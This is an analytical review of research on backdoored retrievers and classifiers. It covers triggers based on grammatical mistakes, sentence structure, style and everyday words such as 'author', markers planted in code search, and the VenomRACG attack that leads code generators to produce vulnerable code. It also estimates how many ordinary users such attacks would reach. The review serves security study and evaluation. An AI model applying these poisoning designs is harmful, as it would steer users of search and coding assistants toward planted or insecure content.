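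Long and colleagues conclude that training with hard negatives alone favours an attacker who wants reach, while a mixture of hard and in-batch negatives favours one who wants to stay hidden. An attacker who only supplies data can't choose the negatives, so the same poisoned pairs could have a success rate anywhere between 3% and 60%. Victims have a good reason to include some hard negatives, since adding 128 of them to the 127 in-batch negatives raised the backdoored retriever's accuracy on error-free questions from 51% to 60%.

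### Which mistakes work

Long and colleagues also trained retrievers on one type of mistake at a time. The altered versions of "What college did John Nash go to?" below only illustrate the types.

| Type | Illustration | k = 5 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb form | "What college did John Nash went to?" | 20.37% | 29.28% |
| Word choice | "What college did John Nash travel to?" | 20.18% | 32.09% |
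| Article | "What college did the John Nash go to?" | 13.19% | 24.21% |
| Noun number | "What colleges did John Nash go to?" | 8.96% | 20.62% |
| Preposition | "What college did John Nash go on?" | 2.22% | 7.38% |

Triggers based on verb-form errors worked about nine times as well as those based on preposition errors. A wrong verb form is nearly always recognisable as a mistake, but changing a preposition or switching from singular to plural often leaves an acceptable sentence, so a retriever can hardly learn to match these changes.

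The test seems to have used WebQuestions, where the mixture of all 27 types scored 12.50% in the full collection and 6.59% in the small one. Verb forms alone scored higher in both. This seems to conflict with their finding that dropping the less frequent replacements from the list lowered the hit rate considerably, which they use to argue for including as many kinds of mistake as possible. Both results can be right if the retriever learns a single consistent type more easily but needs many examples of it. The mixture would still be useful to an attacker because more users make at least one of the mistakes in it.

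Two other settings mattered less. Poisoning a larger share of the training pairs raised the hit rate overall, but going from 15% to 30% did not. Raising the error rate within each sentence made little difference.

The word-choice row is the only one that involves no grammatical mistake. The program replaced words with synonyms from a dictionary database, and the retriever learned to respond to these slightly unusual words about as well as to wrong verb forms. A user who writes correctly but picks an uncommon word could therefore set off such a backdoor, which makes this kind of trigger close to one based on a person's style.

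### Sentence structure and style in text classifiers

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a sentence structure as the trigger for a text classifier. A paraphrasing program rewrites each poisoned text so that it opens with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. "The film is dull" might become "When you watch it, the film is dull." The words vary from text to text, so no particular string reveals the trigger. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) uses the same structure because it is the rarest of the twenty most common structures, which makes poisoned texts easy for the model to distinguish from normal ones.

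Style attacks rewrite the whole text in a recognisable manner. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes one that uses a style-transfer model to make texts resemble the Bible or poetry while keeping their meaning.

Opinions differ on how well such triggers work. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) considers structure and style less effective than words. In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the three on film reviews, poisoning 10% of the training data. In BERT, a small model from 2018, a style trigger succeeded 77% of the time, against 94% for sentence structure and 95% for rare words. In the larger GPT2-XL and Llama 2, style succeeded 99% to 100% of the time and did at least as well as rare words. Style triggers may therefore have been less effective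 mostly because the models were small.

High success rates can mislead here for the same reason as in the grammar experiments. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave the triggered texts to classifiers trained on clean data and counted how often those classifiers also chose the attacker's label. The table shows their results for BERT on film reviews.

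| Trigger | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 |
| Sentence structure | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 |
| Bible style | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 |
| Poetry style | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 |
| Shakespeare style | 85.0% | 91.2% | 6.2 |
| Song-lyric style | 85.3% | 91.5% | 6.2 |

By this measure, most of the success of style triggers does not come from a backdoor. Shen and colleagues give two reasons. Some rewritten reviews (they estimate 21% of those in poetry style) are so unlike the training data that any model would be prone to misclassify them. Rewriting also changes the meaning of some reviews, so that the attacker's label becomes correct.

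The problem is real, but the figures for style look too high to generalise from. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, even the backdoored BERT chose the attacker's label for only 77% of the restyled reviews, lower than any rate Shen and colleagues report for a clean BERT. When Wu and colleagues applied a defence that removes suspicious examples and retrains the model, the rate fell to 22%, so a clean model's rate in their setting must have been far below 80%. The quality of the rewriting probably differed between the two studies.

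The evidence on sentence structure is more consistent. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) still uses the structure from *Hidden Killer* as one of its three standard attacks. Llama 2, retrained on clean data, classified 96% of film reviews correctly when they contained rare tokens but only 79% after the paraphrasing program restructured them. The rewriting itself causes some of the errors, even in a much larger model.

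### Why phrasing has not reached retrieval

Cheng and colleagues used question openings such as "Can you tell me" as triggers, which is the closest example of a phrasing trigger in a retriever. These openings are fixed strings, so the retriever only has to recognise the words. To respond to polite or formal questions in general, a backdoored retriever would have to recognise a pattern shared by many wordings, as the classifiers above did.

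Recognising a phrasing style should in one respect be easier than recognising grammatical mistakes, because a style affects most of a text, while a faulty question may have a single wrong verb. Many newer retrievers are also built on large language models, which evidently pick up style well. Spelling and grammar checkers would leave a style unchanged, though fully rewording the query can remove either kind of trigger.

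Other aspects of retrieval make phrasing style harder to use as a trigger. Long and colleagues could put the same grammatical mistake, such as a wrong verb form, in both questions and passages. But an encyclopedia passage has no counterpart to "Can you tell me" and seldom asks anything politely. A general tone, such as formal or casual, could appear in both, but a question of seven or eight words leaves little room to express it.

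If the trigger were a common style, ordinary passages would also compete with the attacker's. Edited Wikipedia text contains few grammatical mistakes, so nearly all the faulty passages in the grammar experiments were planted. But if just 1% of the 21 million passages shared the trigger style, there would be about 210,000 of them, and the attacker's 10,000 would make up less than 5% of the passages in that style. A retriever that had learned to match queries to passages by style would mostly return harmless ones. Some of these would also appear among the hard negatives during training, which would weaken the backdoor in the same way as the faulty in-batch negatives did. Grammatical mistakes would have the same problem as a trigger in a collection of forum posts or customer emails, where many legitimate passages contain them. The published tests don't cover such collections.

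A rarer style, such as that of the Bible, would avoid the competition, but few users would write queries in it. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), which uses language models to restyle poisoned texts, describes a related trade-off for classifiers. Distinctive styles may work better as triggers but are easier to spot as outliers, so an attacker would look for something in between. More recent work on classifiers and language models has moved in that direction. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) uses subtle style attributes, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses natural styles.

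Anyone who built such a retriever would need to test a clean one on the same restyled questions. Even without a backdoor, a formal question may well bring up more formal passages. Restyling a question can also change its meaning, in which case a working retriever should return different results.

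## Everyday words as triggers in agentic search and code search

A single common word is a simpler trigger than a style. A retriever can detect it in even the shortest question, and the attacker's passage doesn't need to contain anything similar. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026), Xu and colleagues used "author" and "how" as triggers, with the rare symbol "##" for comparison. They attacked agentic search, in which a language model (the agent) searches several times to answer one question. After each search, it reads the results and either writes another query or answers.

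The attacker supplies only the retriever and can't choose the agent's queries, so a backdoor that works in the first search might fail in the second.

### The same attack with three triggers

Xu and colleagues trained a separate backdoored retriever for each trigger, always with 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones. This makes their comparison fairer than TrojanRAG's. They repeated the experiment with two retrievers, E5 and Contriever.

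This version of the attack is meant to deprive the agent of useful evidence. For each poisoned example, the researchers picked a passage that the original retriever scored very low and trained the new retriever to rank it first when the trigger was present. The loss is the same contrastive formula, with the irrelevant passage as the match, summed over all the searches the agent makes for one question. A second term trains the retriever to handle ordinary questions normally.

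The researchers scored the agent's answers by F1, which here measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. If the correct answer is "J. G. Ballard" and the agent answers "Ballard", its one word is right but two are missing, so F1 is 50%. The table gives average F1 over 1,000 questions from each set.

| Question set | Retriever | Trigger | Original retriever, no trigger | Backdoored retriever, no trigger | Backdoored retriever, trigger | Drop caused by trigger (points) |
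|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | E5 | author | 55.5% | 54.0% | 25.6% | 28.4 |
| HotpotQA | E5 | how | 55.5% | 55.9% | 25.0% | 30.9 |
| HotpotQA | E5 | ## | 55.5% | 54.6% | 26.2% | 28.4 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | author | 51.0% | 51.1% | 26.6% | 24.5 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | how | 51.0% | 52.9% | 24.7% | 28.2 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | ## | 51.0% | 52.9% | 26.6% | 26.3 |
| TriviaQA | E5 | author | 72.2% | 72.4% | 46.7% | 25.6 |
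| TriviaQA | E5 | how | 72.2% | 72.0% | 50.5% | 21.5 |
| TriviaQA | E5 | ## | 72.2% | 71.2% | 52.4% | 18.8 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | author | 70.3% | 70.0% | 46.8% | 23.2 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | how | 70.3% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 19.0 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | ## | 70.3% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 18.9 |

The rare symbol has no advantage here. On average, F1 fell by 25.4 points with "author", 24.9 with "how" and 23.1 with "##". Each row comes from a single trained retriever, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

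These scores can't show which backdoor is strongest. On HotpotQA, all six scores with a trigger lie between 24.7% and 26.6%, which looks like a floor, roughly what the agent scores when its evidence is useless and it has to answer from memory. The floor on TriviaQA is higher, probably because language models remember the answers to many trivia questions. Once two backdoors have both reduced the agent's score to the floor, the stronger one can't lower it further. Hit rates for each trigger, or tests with less poisoned data, would distinguish the backdoors better.

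The comparison also lacks a control, because Xu and colleagues tested the original retriever only on unmodified questions. Adding "author" to a question about a helicopter might worsen an ordinary retriever's results too, or confuse the agent. A stray "##" would probably do less of this harm, which may explain why its drops were slightly smaller.

### Questions that already contained "author"

The test on questions that already contained "author" avoids this problem, because Xu and colleagues gave the same unmodified questions to the original and the backdoored retrievers. They apparently used 90 questions from each set, since every exact-match score is a multiple of 1/90.

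| Question set | Retriever | F1, original retriever | F1, backdoored retriever | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | E5 | 56.4% | 21.7% | 34.7 |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 55.8% | 24.9% | 30.9 |
| TriviaQA | E5 | 82.5% | 66.7% | 15.8 |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | 81.1% | 67.2% | 13.9 |

With E5, the number of exact matches fell from 39 to 11 on HotpotQA and from 70 to 56 on TriviaQA. The samples are small, so each drop is uncertain by several points. The agent's memory probably explains the smaller drops on TriviaQA too, since a language model doesn't need to search for facts like who wrote a well-known book.

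This is better evidence for a natural trigger than the grammar experiments provide, because the people who wrote the questions used the trigger word themselves. In the grammar experiments, a program inserted the mistakes.

Xu and colleagues trained the backdoored E5 retriever on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 passes through the data. The backdoor survived, although Kurita and colleagues had expected clean fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor with a common trigger. Even at the most favourable point, F1 with the trigger was 25.5% on HotpotQA (25.6% before the clean training) and 47.5% on TriviaQA (46.7% before). Setting the smallest 30% of the weights to zero before the clean training did not help either.

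"Author" occurs in only about 0.8% of TriviaQA questions, so it may still be too uncommon to test Kurita and colleagues' expectation properly. The word "how" would be a harder test, but this experiment used only "author".

### Promoting one existing article

Another version of the attack keeps a single document in the agent's results throughout the search. Xu and colleagues chose the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral, which was already in the collection, and made it the correct passage for every poisoned training example. The trigger was "author", and the retriever returned three passages per search.

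| Question set | Retriever | Trigger: article found at least once | Trigger: article found in every search | No trigger: article found at least once | F1, no trigger | F1, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | E5 | 100% | 100% | 2.6% | 57.0% | 28.1% |
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 99.9% | 99.8% | 2.7% | 56.6% | 26.5% |
| TriviaQA | E5 | 100% | 100% | 2.2% | 71.2% | 48.7% |
| TriviaQA | Contriever | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.8% | 71.5% | 46.3% |

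The article ranked first in more than 99.7% of searches with the trigger. The original retrievers never returned it for the unmodified questions. As in the nutrition experiment, the retriever only had to learn to move every triggered query toward one fixed document.

An article about an Italian cathedral affected the agent's answers even though it was irrelevant to most of the questions. The agent correctly named the American president's helicopter as Marine One without the trigger, but with the trigger it answered "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the article mentions. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often the agent copied names from the article.

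Questions without the trigger also brought up the article occasionally. With E5 on HotpotQA, this happened for 26 questions in 1,000, and for 22 of them the article appeared in every search. In those 22 cases, the question or the agent's first query must have been enough to activate the backdoor. In the other four, the article appeared in only some searches, possibly because of the agent's own wording. An agent that has to find out who wrote a book may well search for its "author". If so, an everyday trigger can enter a search even when the user never typed it, which would be very unlikely with "##".

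When the cathedral article kept appearing, the agent also made 35% to 59% more searches per question on average, although the researchers had not trained the retriever to cause this. They then built a third version to lengthen searches. They used records of earlier searches to train a scoring model that estimates which passages make an agent stop, and in the strongest variant they trained the retriever to favour passages that scored low. The number of searches rose by 78% on HotpotQA and 88% on TriviaQA, the amount of text the agent accumulated rose by 81% to 87%, and F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. Any attack that supplies irrelevant evidence would probably cause some of this extra searching.

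### Why the trigger lasts through a search

The trigger persists because, in each search, this particular system joins the user's original question to the agent's current query and gives both to the retriever. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed this design in *Agentic-R* to train retrievers to work with search agents, and Xu and colleagues adopted it.

If a user asks, "Where was the author of *Empire of the Sun* born?", the agent might search for the novel, find the writer's name, and then search for "J. G. Ballard birthplace". The second query doesn't contain the trigger word "author", but the retriever receives the original question with each query, so the trigger is present in every search.

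This doesn't guarantee success, because the agent's new query also shifts the vector, and different passages then compete to be retrieved. The training included inputs from successive searches so that the retriever learned to respond to the trigger as the queries changed.

Liu and colleagues included the original question because a passage should help answer the whole question as well as the current query. Leaving it out lowered the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question sets only slightly, from 42.3% to 41.6%. They excluded the agent's earlier queries because including them made retrieval worse.

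An operator could therefore stop resending the question with little downside, and the trigger would then reach the retriever only if the agent repeated it. This would probably weaken "##" more than "author", because an agent has no reason to copy a meaningless symbol into its queries but may need the word "author" to describe what it is looking for. Xu and colleagues did not test such a system.

### Code search: a word in the query and a marker in the code

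In code search, a programmer describes the function they need in ordinary language, and a retriever returns code they can reuse. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, used "file", "data" and "return" as triggers, which are among the 20 most frequent words in function descriptions, excluding words like "the". They avoided rare words because the retriever needs enough training examples that contain the trigger.

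The attack pairs the query word with a separate marker in the code, a short fragment added to a function or variable name, such as "rb" for queries that contain "file". (Studies of code search usually call the marker the trigger and the query word the target.) In the training data, the marker appears in functions whose descriptions contain "file", so the retriever learns to favour marked code when a query contains that word. The attacker then adds the marker to a piece of vulnerable code and gets that code into the collection.

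Sun and colleagues took snippets that ranked about halfway down the results, added the marker and recorded their new position as a percentage of the list, with lower percentages closer to the top. The choice of marker mattered a great deal. With "file" as the query word, four random fragments gave an average position of 44.9%. Four names that are common in all kinds of code, such as "get" and "type", gave 49.4%. Four fragments that often occur in code about files but less often in other code gave 21.3%.

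Over three query words and two retrievers, the best version of the 2023 attack moved snippets from an average of 47.4% of the way down the results to 11.1%. Only 1.6% of the snippets reached the top five, so the attack would seldom affect a programmer who reads only the first few results. When the researchers started with the snippet in eleventh place, 79% reached the top ten and 40% reached the top five. The attack could therefore promote code that already nearly matched the query, but it rarely brought unrelated code to the top.

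It also required a lot of poisoned data, between 5% and 12% of the training pairs depending on the query word. For "file", the researchers poisoned every pair whose description contained the word, which was 6.2% of the total. When they poisoned only a quarter of those pairs, the average position with one retriever was 31.6% instead of 10.4%. An attacker can alter all the pairs when publishing a finished retriever, but not when only contributing code to a public dataset.

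### Why the trigger and the marker differ

In the grammar attack, the same feature served on both sides, so legitimate passages with mistakes could compete with the planted ones. Using a separate marker avoids this. In simplified form, the backdoored retriever's score is

$$s'(q,d) = s(q,d) + b\cdot u(q)\cdot m(d)$$

where s is the ordinary score, b is the bonus learned in training, u(q) is 1 if the query contains the trigger word and 0 otherwise, and m(d) is 1 if the document contains the marker and 0 otherwise. An attacker who wants many victims needs u(q) to equal 1 often and m(d) to equal 1 rarely.

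The rarer the marker, the fewer legitimate functions compete with the attacker's. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found the name "filename" in 3.7% of the Python functions in a widely used dataset. At that rate, about 810 functions in a collection of 22,000 would contain it and get the same bonus as the attacker's. If a marker occurred in one function in 10,000, only about two legitimate functions would share the bonus.

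The separation also makes the attack harder to notice, because each half looks ordinary by itself. The query log contains only programmers' questions about files. The planted code need not contain the word "file", so a defender who suspects that word can't find the code by searching for it, and a defender who finds the marker can't tell from it which queries trigger the attack.

The marker still has to look natural to anyone who reads the code. An earlier attack by Wan and colleagues (2022) used several added lines that did nothing as its marker. Sun and colleagues asked six computer science students to pick out the marked snippets from sets in which a quarter were marked. The students' F1 score, which combines the share of flagged snippets that were marked with the share of marked snippets that were flagged, was 0.87 to 0.98 for the added lines and 0.35 to 0.46 for the altered names. Flagging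 every snippet would have scored 0.40, so the students could hardly recognise the altered names.

The attack on Pavia Cathedral queries needs no marker, since the retriever learns to return one particular article. The collection then contains nothing unusual, but the attacker has to choose that article before training. With a marker, the attacker can plant new code later and have the same retriever promote it.

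### VenomRACG: from search results to generated code

In retrieval-augmented code generation, a language model writes code using retrieved examples. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (December 2025) describes VenomRACG, an attack on such systems. The attack uses "given", "file" and "get" as triggers, each of which occurs in 6% to 8% of the test queries.

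VenomRACG differs from the 2023 attack mainly in where it puts the marker in the training code. The marker replaces whichever name changes the code's vector most when replaced. The marked code then fits its description less well, so relying on the marker helps the retriever more in training. For "file", the hit rate with k = 10 was 63.7%, compared with 28.2% when the marker replaced a name with a similar meaning.

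The researchers planted ten vulnerable snippets in a collection of about 22,000, less than 0.05% of the total. In one setting, the attacker could see the collection when choosing which snippets to plant, and in the other, the attacker had to use public code as a guide. The last two columns give the share of generated programs that contained a vulnerability, as judged by a language model.

| Trigger | Attacker sees the collection | Hit rate, k = 1 | Hit rate, k = 5 | Hit rate, k = 10 | Vulnerable code, GPT-4o | Vulnerable code, DeepSeek-R1 |
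|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | Yes | 10.8% | 36.6% | 51.2% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| file | Yes | 17.6% | 50.0% | 63.7% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| get | Yes | 11.8% | 38.6% | 51.2% | 33.9% | 32.4% |
| given | No | 16.4% | 51.3% | 66.1% | 41.4% | 38.7% |
| file | No | 12.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 29.5% | 24.4% |
| get | No | 11.0% | 42.1% | 53.5% | 29.5% | 32.9% |

Seeing the collection helped the attacker when the trigger was "file" but not when it was "given". The study's abstract highlights a hit rate of 51.29%, which its introduction attributes to an attacker who can see the collection, but the detailed results list that figure under the setting where the attacker cannot see it.

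All three everyday words worked, and the choice of marker mattered at least as much as the choice of word. With "file" as the trigger and an attacker who could see the whole collection, three markers gave hit rates of 40.7%, 56.5% and 63.7% for k = 10. The number of planted snippets mattered even more, as the hit rate rose from 18.8% with one snippet to 92.3% with 100, which made up less than 0.5% of the collection.

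The effect on the generated code is harder to judge. Without any attack, 17.6% of GPT-4o's programs and 7.6% of DeepSeek-R1's were vulnerable, so VenomRACG seems to have doubled the first figure and multiplied the second by three to six. But the researchers also ran the 2023 attack with ten planted snippets. It got one of them into the top ten for only 0.4% to 4% of queries, yet 21% to 26% of GPT-4o's programs and 18% to 23% of DeepSeek-R1's were vulnerable. The retriever returned the planted snippets too rarely for them to explain most of that increase. The clean system may have answered a different mix of queries, or the poisoned training may have changed which legitimate snippets the retriever returned.

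The 2023 attack is therefore probably the better baseline. VenomRACG raised the share of vulnerable programs by 4 to 21 points over that attack with the same trigger and setting. The judge's errors add further uncertainty. In a check on 100 programs, the judge caught 71% of those that human reviewers considered vulnerable and wrongly flagged 23% of those they considered safe.

VenomRACG does not report a false activation rate. It measures how highly the retrievers rank the correct snippet for queries without the trigger word, and the backdoored retrievers do slightly better than the clean one. But as in the grammar experiments, a planted snippet can appear below the correct one without affecting this measure.

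### Markers that work without poisoning

Some words act a little like triggers even in retrievers that nobody has poisoned. Chen and colleagues trained three code-search models on clean data, then searched for names that would raise a snippet's rank for queries containing "file" or "data". In one example, an insecure function with a hard-coded secret key ranked sixth for the query "Read credentials from file". Renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved the function to second.

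This is unsurprising, because code about files often contains the name "filename", and an ordinary retriever learns that association. The names that Chen and colleagues found brought snippets to an average position 24% to 32% of the way down the results, a weaker effect than that of a deliberate backdoor. They say the snippets started in the upper half of the results. If most started near the middle, as in the 2023 tests, the names had a considerable effect, but if the snippets were spread evenly over the upper half, their average position was already about 25% and the names had little effect.

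The experiments on backdoored code search lack a baseline showing how a clean retriever ranks marked code. Sun and colleagues compared marked code in a backdoored retriever with unmarked code in a clean one. They also chose markers that already tended to occur with the query word. For example, Python programmers write the marker "rb" to open a file for reading as raw data. A clean retriever might also rank code with "rb" higher for queries about files, so part of the rise in rank from 47.4% to 11.1% may have come from ordinary training.

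## How often ordinary users set off each kind of trigger

A backdoor with a 100% hit rate affects no ordinary users if none of them type the trigger. Estimating how many people an attack reaches therefore requires the natural frequency and the false activation rate as well as the hit rate. None of the experiments described so far measured all three on a working service, but combining published figures gives rough estimates.

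### The exposure formula

Call a query exposed if its top k results include one of the attacker's passages. With natural frequency f, hit rate h and false activation rate g, the exposed share of all queries is

$$A = fh + (1-f)\,g$$

The first term counts accidental activations and the second counts false ones. The share of exposed queries that contained the trigger is

$$S = \frac{fh}{fh + (1-f)\,g}$$

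The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. If 1% of people have a disease, a test that catches every case but flags 2% of healthy people produces about two false alarms for every real case. For a backdoor, S reaches one half when f = g/(g + h). When f is lower, most exposed queries do not contain the trigger.

The table shows the formula's results for three attacks, using a million queries for each. The first attack promoted the Pavia Cathedral article, with TriviaQA questions and the E5 retriever. The second uses BadRAG's rates for Republican keywords, and the third uses the rates for grammatical mistakes, both on Natural Questions. Only the first attack's natural frequency was measured, by Xu and colleagues on TriviaQA.

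| | "author" | Political keywords | Grammatical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results counted (k) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Natural frequency f | 0.8% | 0.1% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) |
| Hit rate h | 100% | 98.2% | 18.92% |
| False activation rate g | 2.2% | 0.21% | 0.53% |
| Exposed queries with the trigger | 8,000 | 982 | 18,920 |
| Exposed queries without it | 21,800 | 2,100 | 4,770 |
| Share with the trigger (S) | 27% | 32% | 80% |
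| Frequency at which S is one half | 2.2% | 0.21% | 2.7% |

The keyword attack is the most selective of the three. Its hit rate is 468 times its false activation rate, compared with 45 times for "author" and 36 times for grammar mistakes. Yet two thirds of its exposures are false activations, because so few queries contain a keyword. The grammar attack has the lowest hit rate but reaches the most users who typed the trigger, because grammar mistakes are assumed to be so common.

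Returning more results makes the keyword attack less precise. Xue and colleagues report a false activation rate of 0.43% for k = 10, which would lower S from 32% to 19%. At k = 50, S would be only 5%. The hit rate is already close to 100% at k = 1, so it can barely rise, while false activations keep increasing. For mistakes, S falls only from 80% to 69% between k = 5 and k = 50, because the hit rate more than doubles.

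The clean retriever that Long and colleagues tested had the same false activation rate as the poisoned one, so the poisoned training did not cause the 4,770 false activations in the grammar example. The attacker would get about as many exposures just by adding the planted passages to the collection. In the "author" example, all the exposures come from the backdoor, because the original retrievers never returned the cathedral article.

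With a rare token, f is close to zero and nearly all exposures of ordinary users are false activations. But a string that is rare in books may be more common in searches. For example, "mn" is the postal abbreviation for Minnesota, "mb" stands for megabytes, and on a medical service "cf" could mean cystic fibrosis. An attacker who needs a trigger that ordinary users rarely set off would have to check how often it appears in queries to the target service.

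### Whether the clean questions contained "author"

The false activation rate of 2.2% may be an overestimate. Xu and colleagues state that they compared the retrievers on questions without the trigger, but they do not describe removing questions containing "author" from this test. If they used 1,000 unfiltered TriviaQA questions, about eight would have contained the word, and the backdoor would have fired for nearly all of them.

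In that case, about eight of the 22 exposures among the supposedly clean questions were accidental activations. The actual false activation rate would be 14 out of 992, or 1.4%. A million queries would then produce 8,000 accidental activations and 14,000 false ones, raising S from 27% to 36%.

The correction could be larger for HotpotQA, where the article appeared for 26 of 1,000 supposedly clean questions. Xu and colleagues do not report how often "author" occurs in HotpotQA, but they found it in 3.0% of questions in MuSiQue, another multi-step reasoning dataset. If the word is as common in HotpotQA and nobody removed the trigger, about 30 of the 1,000 questions would have contained it, enough to account for all 26 exposures. In that case, the backdoor might hardly ever fire without its trigger. Searching the test questions for "author" would show whether this explanation is right.

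Even a filtered test might misclassify some activations. In their detection tests, Xu and colleagues counted a question as containing the trigger only if "author" appeared as a separate word. The retriever may also respond to "authors", "authored" or "writer". If so, these words would act as additional triggers for users, and the practical natural frequency would be higher than 0.8%.

### How often people type a name, a topic or a common word

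*Verifying Query Logs from Unkown Sources* (Schneg, 2025) cites earlier studies that found named entities, such as people, places and companies, in more than 70% of queries. But any single name an attacker chose as a trigger would appear in only a small fraction of those queries.

SparkToro's *New Research* (2024) analysed 332 million Google searches from about 130,000 American devices between January 2023 and September 2024. About 44% were for brands. The 148 most popular search terms, including "Amazon" and "Netflix", made up almost 15% of the total, an average of roughly 0.1% each. The hundred most popular terms had at least 155,000 searches each, so any term outside that group accounted for less than 0.05% of searches.

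The main dataset excludes terms with fewer than 100 searches. Including them would lower the other terms' shares by about 40%, by SparkToro's estimate of the missing volume. The dataset also counts "netflix" and "is netflix down" as separate terms, but a backdoor triggered by the name would respond to both. The natural frequency of a name is therefore higher than its share as a search term, by an unknown amount.

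The assumed 0.1% for political keywords is about the average share of a single term among those 148. That seems low for a list of 40 keywords that includes "Trump", at least around an election, but it would probably be far too high for a cooking site.

High search volume also doesn't necessarily help an attacker. Most people who enter only "Netflix" want to open the website, and a planted passage can do little to influence them. The attacker needs the smaller group of queries that ask for information about the company, because someone who asks a RAG system about Netflix is more likely to read and use what it retrieves.

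An attack triggered only by one exactly worded question would almost never reach anyone if that wording were as rare as most search terms. In SparkToro's data for September 2024, 59% of the 1.05 million different terms appeared only once. These 612,981 searches made up 2.2% of the total, so each was one search in about 28 million.

How often users set off an everyday-word trigger probably depends more on the type of service than on the word itself. Schneg cites a 2015 study in which 2% to 3% of web queries were questions, so the word "how" and openings like "Can you tell me" would be uncommon in web search. They are probably much more common in chatbot messages, where people write in sentences.

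Chatbots also receive a different mix of requests than search engines. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports an analysis of 1,000 random prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, that classified 61.9% as creative writing or similar assistance, 6.7% as coding and 6.3% as requests for factual information. A name or topic that is common in searches may therefore be rare in prompts, many of which need no retrieval.

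The VenomRACG triggers occurred in 6% to 8% of code-search queries. If coding prompts make up 6.7% of a general chatbot's traffic and contain a trigger like "file" as often as those queries did, coding prompts with that word make up only 0.4% to 0.5% of all traffic. But if the chatbot sends only coding prompts to its code retriever, the word still appears in 6% to 8% of the queries the retriever receives. The relevant f is therefore the trigger's frequency among queries that reach the compromised component, which in agentic search include the agent's own queries.

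### How many queries contain mistakes

The 10% frequency assumed for grammatical mistakes could be much too high or much too low. Long and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that precise data on errors in search queries is unavailable, so they rely on figures from the proofreading company Grammarly and a 2017 marketing article of an average of 39 mistakes per 100 words in social media posts and 13.5 in emails. They infer that mistakes are probably common in searches too.

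This is weak evidence for a grammatical trigger. If every word has the same independent chance of containing a mistake, the email figure implies that 69% of eight-word questions contain at least one, and the social media figure implies 98%. But these figures probably include typos, missing capitals and missing punctuation, which may not activate a backdoor trained on wrong articles and verb forms. People may also write differently, perhaps more carefully, when they search.

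The student essays that supplied the mistakes for the attack had errors in about 6% of their words. At that rate, 39% of eight-word questions would contain at least one mistake. But the students were learning English, and their sentences were longer and more complicated than most searches.

Evidence from actual searches mostly concerns spelling. Google said in 2021 that one in ten queries is misspelled. *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection* (2018) reports a far higher rate, 0.230 to 0.296 spelling mistakes per word, depending on the users' age. The average query had about three words, so more than half of all queries would contain a mistake if the mistakes were spread evenly. The study may have counted names and brands as misspellings, which would explain much of the difference from Google's figure.

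*WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot, found spelling errors in 9% of the queries that users wrote themselves. This is close to Google's older figure, but the study had only 96 users, and eight of them sent 83% of those queries. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well retrievers handle individual writing styles, found writing errors in 37% of 113,850 sentences that online shoppers had written in the past. The shoppers were chosen for the benchmark and the sentences were not search queries, so the percentage can't be applied to searchers in general.

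Standard test questions probably contain too few errors to show how often ordinary users would activate the backdoor. *Exploring Query Categorisation for Query Expansion* (2015) points out that experienced users write the queries in most test collections and seldom make errors, while the logs of working search engines contain many. Even in Natural Questions, only about 0.6% of the questions seemed to contain a mistake that activated the backdoor.

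The next table keeps the hit rate and false activation rate from the grammar example and changes only f.

| Basis for the estimate | Natural frequency | Exposed queries with a mistake, per million | Exposed queries without one, per million | Share with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from Natural Questions | 0.6% | 1,100 | 5,300 | 18% |
| Google's misspelling rate | 10% | 18,900 | 4,800 | 80% |
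| Learners' essays, eight-word question | 39% | 73,800 | 3,200 | 96% |
| Emails, eight-word question | 69% | 130,500 | 1,600 | 99% |

The number of accidental activations varies more than a hundredfold. At the lowest frequency, the attack would add little to what the planted passages achieve with a clean retriever. At the highest, about one query in eight would return a planted passage. These estimates assume that real mistakes activate the backdoor as reliably as generated ones.

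Better data should be easy to collect. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses a rule-based grammar checker to count possible errors in chatbot users' messages. Running a similar program on a search log would give a first estimate of f. The log should contain the queries as the retriever receives them, because many search engines correct misspellings before retrieval.

### Keyword searches without articles

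Queries such as "john nash college" have no article or verb, so a grammar checker would have trouble with them. Much of web search consists of such strings, since queries average about three words and few are full questions. Whether they count as mistakes depends on what the retriever has learned.

In the grammar experiments, article errors alone, including missing articles, gave a hit rate of 13.19% with k = 5. If 97% of a search engine's queries were keyword searches, every keyword search counted as having a missing article, and the hit rate stayed the same, the engine would return planted passages for about 128,000 of every million ordinary queries.

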